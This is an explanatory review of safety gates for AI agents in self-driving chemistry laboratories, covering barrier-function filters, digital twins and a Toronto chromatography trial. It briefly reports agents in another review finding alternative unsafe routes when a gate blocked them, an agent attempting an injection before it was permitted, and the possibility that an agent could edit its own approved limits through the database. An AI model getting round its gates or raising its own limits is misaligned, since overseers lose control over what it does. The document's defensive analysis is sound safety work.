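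These numbers are encouraging about the agent, but they are weak evidence that the gate works. The gate may have blocked nothing because the agent proposed nothing dangerous, or because the gate lacked the rule it needed. A simpler DeepSeek agent also had no blocked actions, and it failed to reach the target pH. Sending the gate deliberately unsafe commands, as in RABIT's trial, would test it better.

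The memory may also create a risk. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe in dangerous ones, because the stored lessons are mostly about completing tasks. An agent that has learned to start with 8 grams of acid might add that much to a beaker whose contents react badly with acid. LabEvolver's gate would still check the pour, but could stop it only if somebody had written a rule that covered it.

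### Hazards nobody has written down

LabGuard treats any two chemicals as compatible unless its table lists them as incompatible. Yang and colleagues describe this lookup as intentionally simple, and it may be adequate for a robot that repeats familiar procedures. It is much less suitable for an agent searching for new reactions, because the combinations most relevant to that search are the least likely to be in the table. A shelf of 50 chemicals allows 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, without counting variations in temperature or amount.

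Safety rules for people sometimes assume the opposite. Washington State's laboratory regulations, for example, treat a chemical by-product of unknown composition as hazardous. If LabGuard likewise blocked every unlisted pair, it would also block much of the laboratory's research. A compromise might be to allow unlisted pairs only in very small amounts, or only after a chemist has approved them.

Industrial accident records suggest that the hazard is usually already documented. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency, reviewed 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions between 1980 and 2001. It found that more than 90% involved hazards already described in the published literature. Yet about 60% involved chemicals that a widely used rating system, which regulators relied on, either did not cover or rated as posing no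 special hazard.

That is encouraging for LabGuard's approach, because software that can read thousands of documents could put much more of this knowledge to use. But CSB also concluded that no list of individual chemicals is adequate, since the danger depends on combinations and on conditions such as temperature, quantity and impurities. About 35% of the accidents were runaway reactions, which produce heat faster than it can escape, and LabGuard has no monitor for heat-releasing reactions. The share of undocumented hazards may also be higher in self-driving laboratories than in factories, which mostly repeat known reactions. CSB has since commissioned a new investigation to update the study.

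Another approach is to add rules as problems appear. *AutoSpec* (2026) proposes updating an agent's safety rules automatically from past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. *AIR* (2026) shows the limits of this approach. It tested rules written by GPT-5 for coding agents, robots and agents that operate computers, and found that one rule usually covered a group of similar risks but a different kind of risk usually needed a new rule. Waiting for a new kind of mistake before adding a rule is more dangerous in a chemistry laboratory, where the first one may start a fire, than in coding, where it may only delete a few files that someone can restore from a backup.

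Wang and colleagues acknowledge that because LabEvolver relies on human-written safety rules, it may be limited in how well it handles new kinds of failure. Few experiments address this problem. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose which samples to measure while people prepared the reactions. It does not settle whether the same safeguards would work if the agent's decisions triggered new reactions.

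Many dangerous reactions raise the temperature or pressure whatever the ingredients are, so a monitor that detects those changes can provide some protection without a table of chemicals or a prediction of how they will react. It has to respond early, though, because a runaway reaction can soon produce more heat than the cooling system can remove.

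## Safe-SDL: a mathematical boundary around what the equipment may do

A monitor that stops the feed when a reactor reaches 80 °C may act too late. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the heat from a reaction can grow exponentially with temperature, while cooling grows only linearly. A good safeguard therefore has to limit how fast the reactor approaches 80 °C.

Control engineers keep machines within set limits using a control barrier function, a formula that lowers the speed at which a machine may approach a limit as it gets closer. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes how such functions guided a simulated walking robot across stepping stones and kept one small wheeled robot a safe distance behind another. In February 2026, *Safe-SDL*, a paper by researchers from several Chinese universities and institutes and the company DP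 Technology, proposed putting such a function between an AI planner and laboratory equipment. It also proposed simulating each operation before the equipment carries it out.

Safe-SDL is attractive because it offers a mathematical proof that the equipment will stay within its limits. The proof holds only if the equations describe the laboratory correctly, which is hard to ensure in a laboratory that exists to try new reactions.

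### Writing down what is safe

Safe-SDL describes the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, that includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions and the amount of each material. The operating domain is the range of values of x in which the system may work. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might allow a car to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather.

Each limit becomes a constraint that software can check. The paper's examples for a chemistry laboratory include keeping a vessel below 80% of its rated burst pressure, keeping solvent vapour below the permitted exposure limit, and capping the total chemical energy stored in the building. Another constraint requires any two materials in contact to be compatible. Software would need something like LabGuard's table to check that, and the check would have the same gaps as the table.

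A reactor at 79 °C is inside an operating domain with an 80 °C limit, but if it holds a lot of unreacted material, it may soon exceed that limit whatever anyone does. Safe-SDL therefore also defines a safe set, the states from which the equipment can always stay within its limits. A function h(x) of the equipment's state x is positive inside this set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The simplest choice for the reactor is h = 80 − T, where T is the temperature in °C, which gives 20 at 60 °C and 0 at the limit. When there are several limits, each has its own h, and none of them may fall below zero.

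### The barrier condition

The mathematics starts with an equation for how the laboratory changes over time:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The barrier condition then limits how fast h may shrink:

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side is simply the rate at which h changes.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| x | State of the laboratory | Temperature, T |
| u | Command to the equipment | Feed rate of a reagent |
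| f(x) | Change that happens without any command | Cooling |
| g(x)u | Change that the command causes | Heating from the reagent |
| h(x) | Distance from the edge of the safe set | 80 − T |
| ∇h(x) | How h responds to a change in the state | −1, because each extra degree lowers h by 1 |
| α | A function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h | γh, where γ is a constant |

With γ = 0.02 per second, h may shrink by at most 2% of its current value per second. The temperature may therefore rise quickly when it is far below the limit, may rise only slowly near it, and must not rise at all at the limit. The central theorem, from Ames and colleagues, is that a system that starts in the safe set stays there under any reasonably smooth controller that obeys the condition, provided that some available command always satisfies it.

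To apply this, Safe-SDL puts a filter between the AI and the equipment. The filter searches for the command closest to the AI's request that satisfies the barrier condition, so a request that is already safe goes through unchanged. RABIT halts the whole experiment when a command breaks a rule, whereas this filter would turn the feed down and let the experiment continue.

### A reactor with numbers

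An illustrative reactor has a heat capacity of 2 kJ/K, so 2 kJ of heat warms it by 1 °C. Coolant at 20 °C removes 20 watts for every degree the reactor is warmer than the coolant. The reagent reacts as soon as it arrives and releases 100 kJ per mole. The limit is 80 °C, and γ is 0.02 per second.

At 60 °C, h is 20, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 °C per second. Heating the reactor at that rate takes 800 watts. The coolant removes another 800 watts, because the reactor is 40 °C warmer than the coolant. The reaction may therefore release up to 1,600 watts, which corresponds to a feed of 0.016 moles per second. The filter would reduce a request for 0.03 to 0.016 and leave a request for 0.01 unchanged.

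At 80 °C the temperature must not rise at all, so the reaction may release only the 1,200 watts that the coolant removes. The filter then allows 0.012 moles per second. If the figures are right, the reactor approaches 80 °C but never passes it.

### When the heat figure is wrong

Suppose the reagent actually releases 200 kJ per mole, perhaps because the agent is trying a reaction that nobody has measured. At 80 °C the filter still allows 0.012 moles per second. The reaction produces 2,400 watts, the coolant removes 1,200 watts, and the remaining 1,200 watts heat the reactor by 0.6 °C per second. The filter still calculates a rise of zero and reports that the barrier condition holds.

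The table shows what happens if the agent always requests at least as much feed as the filter allows.

| Temperature | Fastest rise the filter permits | Feed allowed | Actual rise at 200 kJ per mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 0.8 °C per second | 0.020 mol/s | 1.8 °C per second |
| 60 °C | 0.4 °C per second | 0.016 mol/s | 1.2 °C per second |
| 80 °C | 0 | 0.012 mol/s | 0.6 °C per second |
| 100 °C | Must fall by 0.4 °C per second | 0.008 mol/s | 0 |

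The reactor goes from 60 °C to the 80 °C limit in about 23 seconds and levels off at 100 °C. Above 80 °C, h is negative and the filter reduces the feed, but not by enough. Ames and colleagues point out that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of its safe set, and that a controller obeying the barrier condition will then drive it back. In this reactor, the same wrong figure also weakens the correction, so the temperature stays at 100 °C instead of coming back down.

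Lowering γ slows the approach to the limit, but it also weakens the correction once the reactor has passed it. With γ at 0.005 per second, this reactor would heat at a steady 0.6 °C per second and never level off. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems whose equations are subject to disturbances. That helps with modest errors, but somebody still has to judge how large the error could be.

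A switch that closes the feed valve at 80 °C would be much simpler and do better here, because it uses only the measured temperature and so works whatever the heat of reaction. Another option is to compare the predicted temperature with the measured one, which at 60 °C would show the reactor heating three times as fast as expected. Safe-SDL includes this check and aborts an operation that departs significantly from its simulation. The complete framework might therefore catch the error that its filter misses, provided that closing the valve is enough to stop the heating.

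### Reagent that is already in the flask

Closing the valve works in this example because the reagent reacts as soon as it arrives. Often the reagent does not react right away, for instance because the mixture is too cold or poorly stirred, and unreacted material builds up. The filter can then lower the feed to zero, but it cannot remove reagent that is already in the mixture.

A safety lecture from Masaryk University (2020) gives a standard formula for the temperature a reactor could reach if its cooling failed. The formula multiplies the unreacted fraction by the temperature rise that the full reaction would cause without cooling, then adds the current temperature. A cooling failure does the most damage when the most unreacted material has accumulated.

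Suppose the illustrative reactor takes in 0.016 moles of reagent per second at 60 °C for 50 seconds and nothing reacts. It then holds 0.8 moles of reagent, which could release 80 kJ and heat the reactor by 40 °C, to 100 °C, if the cooling failed. But the temperature is still 60 °C and h is still 20, just as they would be if the reactor held no reagent.

The problem is the choice of h. For machines whose controls have limited power, Ames and colleagues recommend choosing an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking in a car, and treating a state as safe only if starting the manoeuvre there would keep the machine within its limits. In the reactor, the manoeuvre is closing the valve, but each mole of unreacted reagent already in the flask could still heat the reactor by 50 °C. A better h would subtract that potential heating from the temperature margin. At 60 °C, it would allow at most 0.4 moles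 of unreacted reagent, half of what the flask holds in this example.

However, the better h requires measuring how much reagent is left, which a thermometer cannot do. *Safe-SDL*'s appendix works out the simple version of the temperature barrier, in which h is the temperature limit minus the current temperature.

Chemical measurements can also mislead. The same paper describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended product. The mass spectrometer could not tell them apart at first, so the system went on to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was a second kind of measurement. Nobody was hurt, but a safety filter using the same data would have relied on incorrect information about what was in the flask.

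### Barriers that need no prediction

A rupture disc is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure. Neither needs the control software or an estimate of the reaction's current state. If the filter's heat figure is wrong by a factor of two, the disc still bursts at the same pressure.

Limiting quantities works in a similar way. Suppose the feed bottle for the example reactor holds only 0.3 moles of reagent and the reactor starts at 50 °C. If it all reacts at once with no cooling, the temperature rises by 15 °C. If the reaction releases twice as much heat as expected, the temperature rises by 30 °C and just reaches the limit. Underestimating the heat makes the temperature rise proportionally larger, but the heating stops when the reagent runs out. The main exception is a second reaction that starts only when the mixture gets hot. According to the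 Masaryk University lecture, even the desired product may react further and release more heat.

Engineers call this approach inherently safe design because it removes or reduces the hazard itself. Etchells, an inspector at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, lists it alongside preventative and protective measures for reactors that can overheat. *Safe-SDL* recommends it for high-temperature materials research, where some processes pass 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person to react. It suggests, for example, capping the energy available for release and building in enough thermal mass that the equipment would not overheat if cooling failed completely. For biology, the paper instead proposes barriers such as air filters and pressure differences between rooms.

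Passive devices still depend on calculations made beforehand, since a vent that is too small will not protect the vessel. The Joint Research Centre's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a company whose research unit recommended tests in 1989 to measure how fast pressure would rise, so that engineers could size the vents. The production plant did not adopt the recommendations. Managers had also changed the process from adding one ingredient gradually to loading everything at the start, which removed the option of stopping the feed, and a runaway reaction followed.

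Self-driving laboratories usually handle small quantities, so a fixed cap on how much each bottle holds may be the easiest barrier for them to adopt. The cap restricts what the agent can make, and an agent that can request refills may need a cap on those too.

### Lock, simulate, test, execute, confirm

The barrier filter adjusts commands while the equipment is running. Before that, Safe-SDL puts each operation through a transaction. In database software, a transaction is a group of changes that must either all succeed or all fail. For example, a bank transfer should never take money from one account without adding it to the other.

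In the paper's example of the procedure, an AI planner requests the whole dose of catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The system logs the request, locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, and records the current sensor readings. It then runs the operation in a digital twin, which predicts that the temperature will rise sharply to 300 °C, far beyond what the reactor's cooling can handle. The system checks the predicted path against the safe set, finds that it falls outside, and rejects the command before anything moves.

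The planner receives a suggestion to add the catalyst more slowly and submits a new plan to add it drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes, the equipment carries it out under continuous monitoring, and the temperature stays within bounds. Finally, the system confirms that the result matches the plan and releases the lock.

This procedure sensibly checks the whole path instead of only the end point, since a reactor might pass through a dangerous temperature before finishing at a safe one.

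Slow dosing is less protective for a catalyst than for an ingredient, though. Feeding in an ingredient slowly limits how much can react at any time, because the reaction uses it up. A catalyst is not used up, and in a reaction like this one the ingredients may already be in the flask. If something goes wrong after 15 minutes, stopping the drip still leaves half of the catalyst acting on the remaining ingredients. Slowly feeding in one of the ingredients would usually give better control.

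The comparison with databases is also limited because Safe-SDL's rollback cannot separate liquids that have been mixed. Database software can restore both accounts when a bank transfer fails, but Safe-SDL can restore only its earlier record of the experiment, which would be wrong after a partial pour. The paper sensibly requires someone to acknowledge each aborted operation and find its cause before the system tries again.

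The Safe-SDL paper describes the framework's layers as independent, so that a hazard would have to get past several of them to cause harm. This is true of a typing error in a command, but not of a wrong heat of reaction if the digital twin and the barrier filter use the same figure. In the illustrative reactor, a twin that assumed 100 kJ per mole would approve the feed, and so would the filter. The paper acknowledges that new reactions may need conservative assumptions until someone has measured them. An agent that explores new chemistry could need such assumptions for a large share of its experiments.

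### What the laboratory evidence amounts to

*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention and attributes it to the laboratory system UniLabOS, but gives no date, chemicals, reactor size or measured temperature record. The paper that introduces the system, *UniLabOS* (2025), reports four demonstrations on real equipment: liquid handling, a two-step organic synthesis that made 5.3 grams of product, battery research spread over three workstations, and water electrolysis. None involves a runaway reaction, and the system has no control barrier function. DP Technology took part in both projects, so there may be an unpublished run that outsiders cannot check.

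The UniLabOS and Safe-SDL papers also both describe a procedure called CRUTD, but the letters stand for different things. In UniLabOS they stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete, which are operations for tracking materials, while in Safe-SDL they stand for create, read, undergo (a simulation), test and do. UniLabOS does include some of the same steps. It can simulate a sequence of commands to look for collisions, and it records a transfer as complete only after the equipment confirms it and, where sensors allow, a further check confirms it too.

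The electrolysis demonstration comes closest to a safety intervention. When dissolved solids in the water rose to 1,965 parts per million, the system switched from a constant current of 1.5 amps to a constant voltage, and the current fell to about 0.69 amps. This protected the catalyst, and normal operation resumed once the water quality recovered. The result is useful, but a single measurement triggered the switch, and the demonstration used neither a barrier condition nor a simulated transaction.

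Safe-SDL's other main example comes from a particle accelerator. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that has an AI agent write out its complete plan before acting, so that operators can edit or reject individual steps. Safe-SDL describes this approval as a requirement, but operators can switch plan review on and off in Osprey. The facility's policy still requires a person to approve actions that change the accelerator's settings.

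Osprey has since spread to several accelerators. According to *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), Osprey also lets an agent write settings directly at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in the United States. Controls on simultaneous access are looser for these direct writes than at the facility's experimental stations, where a queue admits one user of an instrument at a time. That queue serves the same purpose as the lock in Safe-SDL's transaction. Parts of the framework are therefore in use, but separately and mostly outside chemistry.

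The Safe-SDL paper is labelled version 1.0 and leaves results from real deployments to later versions. Its main argument for such a framework is that AI models score poorly on laboratory-safety benchmarks, which is a good reason to want a safeguard but not evidence that this one works. The paper also lists kinds of accident that self-driving laboratories have reported, including overheating, robot collisions and mixed-up materials, but it doesn't give the numbers or details needed to estimate how many its methods would have prevented.

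### What formal verification covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement in every case the model includes. *Safe-SDL* proposes it for the most critical software, such as the barrier filter and the emergency shutdown, but contains no such proof for its own code. Its example comes from *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), which added a separate safety program to a wheeled inspection robot for nuclear sites.

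The program's one rule is that the robot must stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues proved only that whenever the program registers that the robot is too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. Their verification tool could not handle explicit times, so they replaced "immediately" with "eventually". A robot moving at half a metre per second would cover 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second.

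The program also records that the robot has stopped as soon as it sends the stop signal, without measuring the robot's speed. The proof would therefore still hold if the brakes failed and the robot kept moving.

A second proof shows that whenever there is a stop request, the software that passes commands to the wheels sends a speed command of zero. Neither proof covers the laser sensor, the messaging software or the operating system. Tests in a physical laboratory filled part of this gap. The researchers moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. Like RABIT's developers, they caution that stopping is not always safe.

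A chemical reactor would be harder to verify than this robot. *Safe-SDL* notes that verification tools have to replace continuous processes with simplified steps, and that the proven parts of such systems are usually a small fraction of the code. A proof could rule out a sign error in the filter, like the one in RABIT's description of the laboratory, but it could not reveal that the reaction releases twice as much heat as the filter assumes.

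### VERID: a digital twin with real pipettes

The best evidence so far on simulating before acting comes from VERID, a Google system that connects AI agents to a liquid-handling robot. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and cites Safe-SDL as an influence. VERID's digital twin tracks the position of each item on the robot's deck, the volume in each well and the state of each pipette tip. Before the robot runs any block of commands, VERID copies the twin and tries the block on the copy. It repeats the check against the latest state when the agent sends the block to the robot.

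In one experiment, an agent powered by a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long. The agent immediately changed its plan and mixed the liquid with seven tips.

That workaround then caused a problem the twin did not predict. Measurements from the eighth channel were 28% to 47% lower than the rest, which made it look faulty. The agent designed a diagnostic experiment and found that the eighth channel was fine. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, which added about 4.9 microlitres, or 41%, to what they delivered.

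In another experiment, each step was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye. The twin's volumes added up correctly, but dense dye had settled at the bottom of the wells, and about 70% of it carried over to the next step instead of 50%. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the full explanation by watching video of the wells. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and changed the mixing, the dilutions came out close to the target.

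VERID's twin is good at geometry and bookkeeping but much weaker on how liquids behave. The errors did no harm because the trials used only food colouring and water. With a reactive ingredient, an unexpected 41% could matter a great deal. Delley and colleagues say that VERID also checks chemical compatibility, but the trials did not test that check on dangerous combinations, nor did they test predictions of reaction heat.

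The twin's long memory let an agent resume where it left off when communication failed during the fourth of four dilution series. Agents can also learn from errors. Rules recorded from one group of runs, such as a minimum volume for reliable transfers, helped a later agent plan better measurements. VERID stores these lessons as written notes and formulas for agents to consult. Adding them to the simulator, which agents cannot skip, would be safer than relying on notes they can ignore.

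### The auditable laboratory

In October 2026, some of Safe-SDL's developers published a follow-up, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues). It makes Safe-SDL one part of a larger design that also includes a benchmark, the software that runs the equipment, and an AI model that controls both robot arms and instruments. The new gate checks each command's format and whether the equipment is available, then monitors the experiment until it ends, including during long waits while something reacts or cools.

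The gate's main rule sets a maximum temperature, a maximum contact force for the robot, and a minimum distance between the arm and glassware. The gate divides the margin to each limit by a fixed scale so that degrees, newtons and centimetres become comparable, and takes the smallest result as the safety score. If the score falls below a threshold, or a sensor stops sending fresh data, the gate blocks further actions and starts a safe response prepared in advance.

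This gate is less ambitious than the barrier filter and probably more robust. Its score comes from measurements, so a wrong heat of reaction cannot distort it. A threshold equivalent to 5 °C would close the illustrative reactor's feed at 75 °C whether the reagent released 100 or 200 kJ per mole. But the gate checks only present and past conditions, so reagent that has built up in the flask could still carry the temperature past the limit. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that predicted measurements do not certify future safety, and they leave unknown reactions and any hazard outside the written rules to separate controls and human approval.

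The new design also handles failed operations more realistically. Each device must list its irreversible actions, and the software can require higher-level approval for them or forbid automatic retries. The software also distinguishes commands a device has accepted from those it has completed. The log links each command to the measurements and safety decisions behind it, so an investigator could tell whether an accident began with the AI, the gate or the equipment.

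Most of this does not exist yet. The team has built the basic control engine, connections to devices, and a database that logs commands and replies. It has not yet trained the AI model or run the full checks on the gate and the log. Anyone with administrator access could also alter the current log, whereas the original Safe-SDL paper called for signed records that nobody can change.

Zhang and colleagues plan to run the tests that the February paper lacked. They want to introduce faults such as overheating, slipping grippers and lost connections, and compare runs with the gate on and off, using simulations or carefully assessed set-ups in which physical interlocks stay active. They would count the hazards the gate stops and the safe actions it blocks by mistake, and measure how long the equipment takes to reach a safe state. They had not reported any results from these tests by October 2026.

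## The Toronto agent that cannot reach its instrument directly

In November 2026, a month after Zhang and colleagues published the design of their largely untested gate, a group at the University of Toronto reported its own trial on a working instrument. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes an agent that decides which samples to measure and interprets the results. It can use the instrument only by sending a request to other software, which checks the request and runs it if it passes.

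The question is practical in Toronto. The Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* counts 50 self-driving laboratories at the University of Toronto, and the consortium's director, Alán Aspuru-Guzik, leads a group building agents to work in them.

### The plate and the instrument

The instrument was a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer attached. It pumps a tiny amount of sample through a column that separates the ingredients, then weighs the molecules of each one. Each run of a sample is called an injection.

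The reaction converted a simple starting material into a dye with the help of an oxidant. The agent proposed testing six oxidants in four amounts each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed the design. People then did all the physical preparation. They pipetted 28 wells by hand, left the plate for 16 hours, stopped the reactions, filtered the mixtures and loaded the plate into the instrument. The reactions were over before the agent controlled any equipment.

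Choosing what to measure still took some judgement. Some oxidants used up nearly all of the starting material but made very little dye, so an agent that measured only how much starting material was left would have picked the wrong ones.

### One request and its four checks

Suppose the agent decides to measure well E4, which holds the largest dose of the fifth oxidant.

The first check runs in the agent process, the program on the laboratory's server that hosts the language model. It confirms that the request is complete, that nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and that a person has approved the campaign. It also confirms that E4 is a permitted well and is not already waiting, that the budget has injections left, and that the measurement method is the approved one. If anything is wrong, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

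The request then goes to the backend, which keeps the laboratory's records. The request carries a digital token that limits the agent to the projects of the person it is working for. The backend confirms that E4 is a registered sample and opens a measurement record before the run joins the queue, so even a run that fails later is recorded.

The device service comes next and runs on the computer that controls the instrument. It reserves the instrument so that two sessions cannot use it at once, much like the lock in Safe-SDL's transaction. It also checks the method against the laboratory's own list and confirms that the queue has room and the instrument is available.

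The last check comes immediately after a run is submitted, when the software queries the instrument's status and can see if the run failed to start. Like RABIT's comparison after each command, this check detects faults but does not prevent them.

When the run ends, a simple background program called the watcher copies the data into the project's workspace and wakes the agent. The agent reads the saved state of the campaign each time it wakes, so it can continue from the same point after a server restart.

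The four checks overlap less than one might expect. As the paper describes them, only the first check enforces the injection budget, the list of wells, the execution switch and the emergency stop, and it runs in the same program as the agent. The device service has the list of acceptable methods and the queue length, but not the number of injections the researcher allowed, so a bug that skipped the budget check in the agent's program would probably allow extra injections. Giving the device service its own copy of the budget to check against would prevent this with fairly little work.

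### Who decides what runs

*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conversational authority, which covers interpreting a goal and proposing actions, from execution authority, which covers determining what finally runs. If a model writes a script and a computer runs it unexamined, the model has both. In Toronto, the agent has conversational authority, and the laboratory's services have most of the execution authority.

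Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial research organisations. They wanted to make requests in plain language, but also wanted any computation that enters the scientific record to run the same way every time. None of the 20 existing systems in the review scored highly on both. The proposed solution, which its developers have not yet tested, is a gate that approves a whole workflow at once, including how its steps depend on each other.

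The Toronto gate checks each request separately. That is reasonable for injections, which hardly affect one another, but it would work less well where the danger comes from a combination of steps, such as closing a door while a robot arm is still inside.

Separating the two kinds of authority need not make an agent slower. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) describes a related system for computational chemistry in which fixed software runs each calculation and calls the language model only where scientific judgement is needed. On six university-level exercises, this cut the cost of the model by 80% and the time by a factor of 4.5 compared with the group's previous design. Those savings came from calculations, though, and a laboratory instrument takes the same time whatever controls it.

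### One approval, one switch and two ways to stop

The researcher approves limits for the whole campaign, not each injection. After the researcher explains the campaign's purpose, the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may use. These appear on a card with buttons to approve or deny. Once the researcher approves them, the agent can work without asking again, and the software checks every submission against them.

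A single approval at the start suits a fast laboratory, but here the agent drafts its own limits, so the protection depends on somebody reading the card. An injection count is easy to judge, but a custom method takes more expertise. Before the card appears, the software rejects methods the instrument cannot run, which helps a little.

The main text presents the separate execution switch as a general permission for the agent to act, while an appendix lists two specific powers it grants: registering a new plate and submitting single injections outside a campaign. A researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that changes anything. A laboratory copying the design should make sure that turning the switch off also halts an already approved campaign.

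There are two ways to stop the agent. A Stop control cancels whatever it is doing. The emergency stop goes further by withdrawing permission to act, refusing new submissions and keeping the watcher from waking the agent until a person releases the stop. Neither interrupts an injection that is already running.

So the emergency stop halts the agent rather than the instrument, unlike the button on Agilent's plate-handling robot, which stops the robot. Letting a measurement finish is harmless and avoids the problem of stopping halfway. The paper does not specify what happens to runs already in the queue. The queue can hold 20 runs, and the team's simulations assumed about 15 minutes for each, so a full queue would keep the instrument busy for about five hours.

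Nobody used either control during the campaign, which the team lists as a limitation. The team also has not tested a campaign in which a predefined warning sign pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue.

### Twelve refusals in 52 minutes

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

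| Reason | Times | Where the check ran | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had switched on agent execution | 1 | Agent process | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process | Two sets of limits for one experiment |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent process | A possible endless loop of submissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process | Two injections spent on one well |
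| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Device service | Two sessions competing for the instrument |
| The queue was full | 1 | Device service | More runs than the queue could hold |

The first row is the clearest case of a person keeping authority over the agent. The agent tried to start an injection before it had permission, and the software blocked it. The agent then posted the request in the shared workspace for the researcher, who turned on the switch.

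Most of the other refusals, nine of the 12, involved duplicate requests, a busy instrument or a full queue. These checks are useful because an agent that resubmits the same job all night can waste a lot of solvent and instrument time. But the agent never requested an unapproved method or went over its budget, so the campaign provides little evidence about how the software would handle a request that clearly broke the approved limits.

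The agent responded sensibly to refusals. It resubmitted the wells one by one when the instrument was busy and waited when the queue was full. It had instructions to treat a refusal as information it could use to correct its actions. The transaction agents in Dantas and colleagues' review, by contrast, often found another unsafe route when a gate blocked them. The Toronto agent had fewer routes to try because every injection had to go through the same services.

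### Eight hours and 27 minutes

The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. During that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results, presumably including some from runs already in the queue. After the first 52 minutes, there were no more refusals until the campaign's last injection was over.

The campaign used 20 injections. Sixteen were for wells that nobody had measured yet, and the agent used the other four for additional or repeat injections. The 12 injections outside the campaign were 11 single ones made before its approval and a solvent blank. Twenty-six of the 28 wells gave usable data. The agent correctly suspected that the other two had failed because the sample had not transferred properly.

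The agent's conclusions held up well. Potassium permanganate made far more dye than the other oxidants, whose best wells reached only about 8% of its top result. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also put permanganate far ahead. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a sample the team made for comparison confirmed it. The agent also noticed an impurity in the weakest wells and reported those results as upper limits. Each condition had only one well, so small differences between the middling oxidants mean little.

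None of the four checks examines this kind of reasoning, and an agent can misread its data while staying within every limit. *La Agente Óptima* cites a 160-experiment catalysis campaign in which a language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. In the paper's own trials, a light behind a droplet shifted slightly, a camera system failed to take two measurements, and the software recorded each failure as the worst possible score. This wrongly steered the search away from a promising group of mixtures. The agent later spotted the recording mistake, but it had no access to the camera images that would have shown why the measurements failed.

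In Toronto, an error like that would have wasted a few injections. If the agent's next step were a new reaction, a command gate might approve it because the request was well formed and within budget, even though the agent's reasoning was wrong.

### The limit that changed outside the approval process

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided that the agent should measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign's record without a new approval card.

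The change itself was not reckless, since the person in charge made it and it concerned a harmless measurement. The campaign ended after 20 injections, so the agent stayed within even the original limit. When the researcher later asked to rerun the two failed wells, the agent resubmitted one of them, which would have been the 21st injection. The device service refused because someone was operating the instrument directly in the manufacturer's software.

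The design flaw is more serious. The software compares each request with the limit in the record, so its protection depends on the controls over who can edit that record. A typing error could turn 30 into 300, and the software would then enforce 300. According to the paper, the agent may not change its own limits, and its listed tools include none for doing so. But the service that hosts the agent writes to the database that stores the campaign plans and the ledger of results. If the agent found a way to write to that database itself, it might be able to raise its own limit.

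The obvious fix is an amendment form that shows the old and new limits and requests approval again. The software could also store a signed copy of each approved card and block any run if the working record no longer matched it, which would catch both accidental and deliberate edits. The original Safe-SDL paper recommended signed records for its logs, and signing seems at least as important for limits.

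This campaign needed an amendment within 20 minutes. Research plans change as soon as people see a few results or think more about what they want. If the official route cannot accommodate these changes, people with access to the database will go around it, usually for a good reason. A laboratory could make such workarounds less likely by treating amendments as a normal part of the work from the start.

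The 11 single injections before approval did not count towards the campaign's limit, so the number on the approval card covered only about two thirds of the injections the agent submitted. Capping the agent's total use of the instrument would require a limit that applied to both single injections and campaigns.

### How well the agent worked within its limits

The researcher asked for every well, so the physical campaign could not show whether the agent was good at choosing which wells to measure. The team tested this afterwards in 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets ranging from 1 to 28 injections. They kept the agent, powered by Claude Opus 5, and its checks, but replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the recorded measurement for each well the agent selected.

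| Injection budget | Simulated campaigns | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that a random choice includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 0 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 | 8 | 57% to 100% |

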